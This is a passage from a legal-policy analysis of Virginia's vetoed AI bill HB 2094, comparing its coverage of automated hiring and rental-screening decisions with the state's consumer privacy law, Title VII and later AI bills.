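The rest of the bill supports the alternative reading. The sentence begins by imposing a duty on "the deployer," without distinguishing large companies from small ones. If correction were available only where the VCDPA already granted it, the clause would have added little beyond requiring companies to offer it after a refusal. The instruction to construe consumer rights broadly also supports this reading. A small deployer would probably have had to offer correction, but the phrase "pursuant to" gave it a reasonable argument that it did not have to.

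### A landlord with its own scoring tool

Suppose a for-profit landlord that sells no personal data builds a machine-learning tool to score rental applicants. The tool uses each applicant's application form, along with rental history that the landlord gets directly from the applicant's previous landlords. It rejects anyone who scores below a cutoff, and nobody reviews the result.

The landlord in this example falls outside the VCDPA's general exemptions, such as those for nonprofits and for companies under federal financial or health privacy rules. The example also leaves out credit reports because the VCDPA exempts some credit-report data. A business that uses a consumer report is exempt when it handles information about a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation, to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates and authorizes what it does. HB 2094 had no matching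 exemption.

If the landlord handles the data of 30,000 Virginians a year, the VCDPA does not apply. Because the landlord sells no data, its threshold is 100,000 people, not 25,000. If it handled the data of 150,000 Virginians, the VCDPA would apply. HB 2094 would have applied in both cases.

The annual count includes past applicants whose files are still stored, because the VCDPA's definition of processing includes storage. A landlord that receives 30,000 new applications a year, each from a different person, and keeps every file would hold 120,000 by the fourth year and be over the threshold. Elsewhere in this section, the figures of 30,000 and 150,000 are totals that include old files.

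The landlord might instead design the tool for a leasing agent who reads each application, considers the score and sometimes overrules it. HB 2094 would not have applied, because the score would no longer be a "substantial factor" in the decision. A substantial factor had to be the "principal basis" for the decision, and the score could be that only if human review or "meaningful consideration by a human" was missing. The agent provides both. The VCDPA would still apply if the landlord were large enough, because the score is still automated processing that helps the landlord decide.

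| | Data on 30,000 Virginians | Data on 150,000 Virginians |
|---|---|---|
| The score decides automatically | HB 2094 only | Both laws |
| An agent meaningfully reviews each score | Neither law | VCDPA only |

Each law covers a landlord that the other leaves out. An applicant rejected automatically by the smaller landlord could have demanded reasons and an appeal under HB 2094 if the refusal rested on what a previous landlord had reported, but she has no right to opt out under the VCDPA. If an agent at the larger landlord reviews an applicant's score, the applicant can opt out under the VCDPA, but HB 2094 would not have given her a right to an explanation. Even if Baker Donelson were correct that the opt-out covers only decisions that are solely automated, the larger landlord would need a data protection assessment if the scoring posed a foreseeable risk of harm.

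This works only if the agent's review is real. An agent who approves every recommendation without thinking provides human review but no meaningful consideration. HB 2094's definition of "principal basis" joins the two with "or," which most naturally means that the lack of either one is enough, so the tool would still have been covered. A landlord could have argued that both had to be missing. Colorado's privacy rules, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership quotes, use very similar wording and let consumers opt out when a person reviews an automated result without meaningfully considering it. The resemblance suggests that one half of HB 2094's definition was meant for decisions with no human review and the other for review without meaningful consideration, though it doesn't prove that Virginia's drafters borrowed from Colorado's rules.

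In *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), EPIC warned that companies could exploit this part of the bill by deciding for themselves that their systems fell outside the definitions, as it said companies had done under a New York City law. A landlord could have described its tool as advisory even if its agents almost always followed its recommendations. The Attorney General would then have needed evidence of how the agents actually used the tool.

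The larger landlord might also resist an opt-out request by arguing that the VCDPA exempts scoring as a step taken at the applicant's request before a lease. But the Code of Virginia's *Limitations* section would require it to prove that the scoring was reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. This would be difficult for a landlord whose agents already read every file and could decide without the score.

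If the larger landlord also used credit reports, the VCDPA would not cover its use of that data to the extent that the federal credit-reporting law governed the scoring. HB 2094 would still have applied if the score automatically determined the decision. If an agent meaningfully reviewed each score, neither law would have covered that use.

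## Did the privacy law already cover the harms HB 2094 addressed?

The VCDPA covered some of the harms HB 2094 addressed, but not those in hiring, which was Maldonado's example of the problem. Civil rights law already let a rejected applicant sue over a discriminatory screening tool. HB 2094 would have added duties to check such tools before anyone complained. After the veto, Virginia still had no law that clearly imposed those duties on private employers.

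### The case that existing law was enough

In one sentence of the veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), Governor Youngkin wrote that many current laws already give companies responsibilities relating to "discriminatory practices, privacy, data use, libel, and more." "Privacy" and "data use" most obviously refer to the VCDPA, but Youngkin did not name it or any other statute, or explain which harms each law covered. Most of the message is about the economy. Youngkin argued that the bill would discourage investment and burden startups that lack large legal departments.

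Youngkin's veto message also cites his Executive Order 30 of 2024 as a safeguard. That order sets rules for AI in the state's executive branch, so it affects private companies only when they supply AI to state agencies. It doesn't protect someone turned down by a private landlord or employer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, had made a fuller version of the argument in a letter of February 19 urging a veto. The Chamber wanted lawmakers to write new rules only where existing laws fell short. It complained that the General Assembly had not analyzed whether Virginia law already applied to the harms the bill addressed, and that HB 2094 did not fit with laws such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights statute. The Chamber did not identify a specific conflict between the bill and that act.

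The legislature had at least studied the subject. Its technology commission, JCOTS, published Palissery's report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) two months before the 2025 session, and Maldonado sat on the commission's AI subcommittee. But a general study of AI policy may not be the law-by-law review the Chamber wanted.

The Chamber also objected that HB 2094, unlike the VCDPA, had no explicit relief for small businesses. The bill did lack the VCDPA's size thresholds. But this objection weakens the claim that existing law was enough, because the VCDPA cannot protect people turned down by companies too small for it to cover. The Chamber's figure that 98% of small businesses use AI-enabled tools also overstates how many the bill would have affected, because HB 2094 covered only systems intended for consequential decisions.

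Some lawyers did name the VCDPA. Four days after the veto, the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), a follow-up to Ogletree Deakins's article on the bill, warned companies that they were not "off the hook" because the VCDPA, consumer protection statutes and anti-discrimination law still governed AI. It noted that a company could be liable for biased hiring decisions. It also said that without the bill, Virginia would not explicitly require algorithmic impact assessments, new disclosures or formal risk management programs.

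The VCDPA's most direct rule on discrimination, in the Code of Virginia's section on controllers' duties, bars companies from using personal data in ways that break anti-discrimination laws. If a large landlord's scoring tool broke fair housing law, the landlord would probably violate the VCDPA too, and the Attorney General could seek penalties under it.

This rule doesn't define discrimination and relies on other laws to do so. HB 2094 similarly relied on other laws, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Youngkin therefore had a point, since the bill would have done little to change which results counted as discrimination. Most of what it added was about prevention.

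### The résumé test

Suppose a company with 200 employees in Virginia buys software that scores résumés and rejects the lowest-scoring half before a recruiter sees them. The vendor trained the software on the company's past hires, most of whom were men, and it gives women lower scores than men with the same qualifications.

The VCDPA would not help a woman whom hiring software rejects. It exempts data that a company collects about job applicants and uses in that context, which clearly includes a résumé sent in for a job. The ban on discriminatory processing, the right to opt out and the assessment requirement therefore don't apply to that data. Oddly, the VCDPA's list of important decisions includes employment opportunities, though this may still matter for people who have not applied. If a recruiter bought data about thousands of Virginians and used software to choose whom to invite to apply,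 those left out would have a better argument that the exemption did not apply.

Whether HB 2094 would have covered her is less certain. It listed "access to employment" among its consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Ogletree Deakins reconciled the two by reading the bill to cover job applicants, who act for personal reasons, but possibly not employees whose employers use AI to track their productivity.

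HB 2094 probably counted job applicants as consumers, since "access to employment" would otherwise have almost no effect. The VCDPA supports this reading. It defines a consumer in nearly the same way but separately exempts applicants' data, which would be largely unnecessary if the definition already left applicants out. HB 2094 did not copy that exemption. Still, an employer could have argued that applying for a job is an employment context in the ordinary sense of the words. Consumer advocates at EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to delete the employment exclusion so that the bill would protect workers too, but it stayed in the enrolled text.

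The employer could also have argued that the software only performed a "preparatory task" before the recruiter's assessment, since the bill excluded such tasks. That argument is plausible for a tool that puts résumés in order and leaves them all for the recruiter to read. It is much weaker for a tool that rejects half of them, because nobody assesses those applicants further.

Even if HB 2094 had applied, it would have given this applicant few rights she could exercise herself. She would have had no right to reasons or an appeal, because the software relied only on the résumé she supplied. The bill would have helped her mainly through the duties it placed on the employer and the vendor before the decision.

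Among existing laws, civil rights law most clearly covers a job applicant. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers with at least 15 employees and forbids discrimination in hiring by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. It still applies when the employer uses software in hiring. Title VII is harder to apply to the software's vendor, because it covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a vendor may be none of these. HB 2094 would have placed duties directly on the vendor as a developer.

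| | VCDPA | HB 2094 | Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects job applicants | No, their data is exempt | Probably | Yes, at employers with 15 or more employees |
| Requires a review of the software before use | No | Yes | No |
| Requires notice to applicants | No | Yes, if the software interacts with them | No |
| Lets applicants sue | No | No | Yes, after a complaint to a government agency |

The VCDPA mostly leaves out several of the listed decisions, including hiring. It also exempts most banks, insurers, hospitals and universities. The law has the most practical effect on housing, but only for large for-profit landlords. HB 2094 also required little of banks and insurers, so its clearest additions were hiring, private education and smaller landlords.

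### A remedy afterwards and a duty beforehand

A right to sue helps only someone who suspects discrimination. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the software scored anyone else, and may not know that the company used software at all. To prove a disparate impact, she would need to compare results across groups of applicants, and the employer or vendor holds the records of those results. She could obtain the records in a lawsuit, but she would first need some reason to sue.

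The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm by giving employers a reason to test their software. But testing can also produce evidence for a plaintiff, which gives a cautious employer a reason to avoid it. A legal duty to review the system removes that choice. This is the best argument for Maldonado's "both-and" position that Virginia needed checks before harm occurs as well as penalties afterwards.

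An employer could have completed HB 2094's impact assessment and still missed the problem by describing the risk of discrimination in general terms, without comparing scores for men and women.

The VCDPA already requires businesses to assess some decisions before any harm occurs. A covered landlord, for example, must assess profiling that poses a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. For job applicants, however, existing Virginia law provides only a remedy after the harm has occurred.

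A clause in HB 2094 would have preserved existing causes of action, so a job applicant could still have sued under Title VII. The bill's presumption of reasonable care probably would not have protected the employer in that suit, because it concerned the duties in the bill itself.

### Enforcing the privacy law

Where the VCDPA does apply, its effect depends on enforcement by the Attorney General. JCOTS's November 2025 study of that office, *Government Organizational Structure*, describes a Consumer Privacy Unit of two attorneys and two other staff, in an office of about 585 people. The unit also enforces Virginia's genetic privacy law and the federal children's online privacy law.

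The Attorney General's office told the commission that the VCDPA's mandatory cure period limits the office's ability to publicize outcomes or hold companies accountable in court, because it cannot sue over a cured violation. The number of public lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often companies break the law or how often the office intervenes. The office and a company could resolve a dispute over profiling entirely through private letters.

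A chance to cure also suits some violations better than others. A company can add a missing paragraph to its privacy notice in a few days. A landlord that has used a discriminatory score for a year can stop using it, but the applicants it rejected have already lost those apartments to other tenants. The VCDPA does not define a cure, so the landlord could argue that stopping was enough.

HB 2094 would have relied on the same office for enforcement. The commission recommended a new technology unit with 11 positions, five for attorneys, costing about $1.25 million a year. It would also include a technologist who could examine how a scoring system works. Such a unit might do as much for people rejected by software as some of the new duties in HB 2094.

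### Replies to the veto

Maldonado did not answer Youngkin's point about existing law in the statement quoted in Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). She said that the bill "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in areas such as housing, health care and education. This overstates the bill, which required only reasonable care against discrimination. A company that took such care could have complied even if its system still discriminated. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had asked senators for an outright ban on discriminatory AI tools because the bill did not contain one.

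In a radio interview the week before the veto, Maldonado promised to try again and repeated the comparison with social media. The comparison is an argument for acting early, but it does not identify a harm that current law misses. The hiring example is a better illustration of such a harm.

Consumer groups disagreed with Youngkin about existing law. They agreed with Maldonado that Virginians needed more protection from automated decisions, but doubted that HB 2094 would provide much of it. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, said the bill's "serious shortcomings" would have let many companies avoid complying. Pluribus News reported that consumer groups appeared to welcome the veto. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had opposed the bill unless senators amended it to, among other changes, let harmed consumers sue and remove the presumptions that favored companies. The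 enrolled bill included neither change.

A University of Virginia study suggested that consumer protection laws lack "clear, proactive labeling requirements" for AI-generated content, according to Radio IQ's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws* (2025). Legislators discussed the study at a JCOTS meeting in September 2025. HB 2094 would have addressed this gap in part, because it generally required developers to make AI-generated audio, video and images identifiable, according to Ogletree Deakins. The finding supports that part of the bill but, as reported, has no bearing on whether existing law protects people from biased decisions about jobs or loans.

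### How the privacy law has shaped other AI bills

The clearest evidence of Maldonado's view of the VCDPA is HB 2250, her 2025 bill to amend it. She would have had little reason to propose changing the law if she thought it was adequate. The bill would have made the cure period discretionary, but that change did not become law, since JCOTS still described the period as mandatory ten months later.

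The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2250* (2025) would have connected AI to a third statute, the Virginia Consumer Protection Act, which is the state's general law against deceptive business conduct. The bill would have added violations of its new rules on AI training data to the practices banned by that act. Consumers can sue under the act, so HB 2250 might have allowed the kind of private lawsuit that HB 2094 ruled out. JCOTS also issued a brief on training data transparency that year, according to *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (2025) from the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's nonpartisan research body.

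By 2026 the VCDPA had become a test for new AI bills. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs both JCOTS and the House technology committee, set out three conditions for such bills in VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). A bill could not conflict with the VCDPA, cost the state a significant amount, or clash with an executive order in which President Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's share was nearly $1.5 billion.

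Hayes's first condition is different from Youngkin's argument. Two laws can cover the same decision without conflicting. A company could have complied with both HB 2094 and the VCDPA, although the bill's reference to the VCDPA for correcting data was unclear. A bill like HB 2094 might therefore meet this condition even if Youngkin were right that it was unnecessary.

The condition about federal money seems to have mattered more in practice. Legislators whose bills failed in 2026 mainly blamed Trump's order. One bill put off until 2027, by Senator Saddam Azlan Salim, would have required health insurers to disclose their use of AI in claims decisions, a subject close to HB 2094's. The committee also put off Maldonado's bill on children's use of chatbots. Youngkin had left office by then, and Governor Abigail Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors while taking the broadband money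 into account.

Another proposal, a bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026), describes a program under the Attorney General that would receive and refer complaints about harm from technology, including automated decision-making tools. The program would also support compliance with existing laws such as the VCDPA. This could help people use the rights they already have, but it would not extend the VCDPA to job applicants.

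JLARC spent much of 2026 on a broader study. Its instructions included identifying areas outside state government that AI was likely to affect substantially and that "could require state government regulation" (JLARC, 2026). Those areas could include the decisions HB 2094 covered.

The findings reported in October mostly concerned the government's own use of AI. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) added that JLARC also wanted more expertise for writing AI laws. The first finding undercuts Youngkin's use of Executive Order 30 as evidence of established safeguards. Neither finding settles whether the VCDPA adequately protects people from private companies, since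 the law does not apply to state agencies.

Hayes had urged caution in early 2026, but on the day JLARC presented its recommendations, he said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*). Chatbots may come first. A few days earlier, lawmakers had approved priorities for regulating them that focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). Rules of that kind would not change a rejected job applicant's position.
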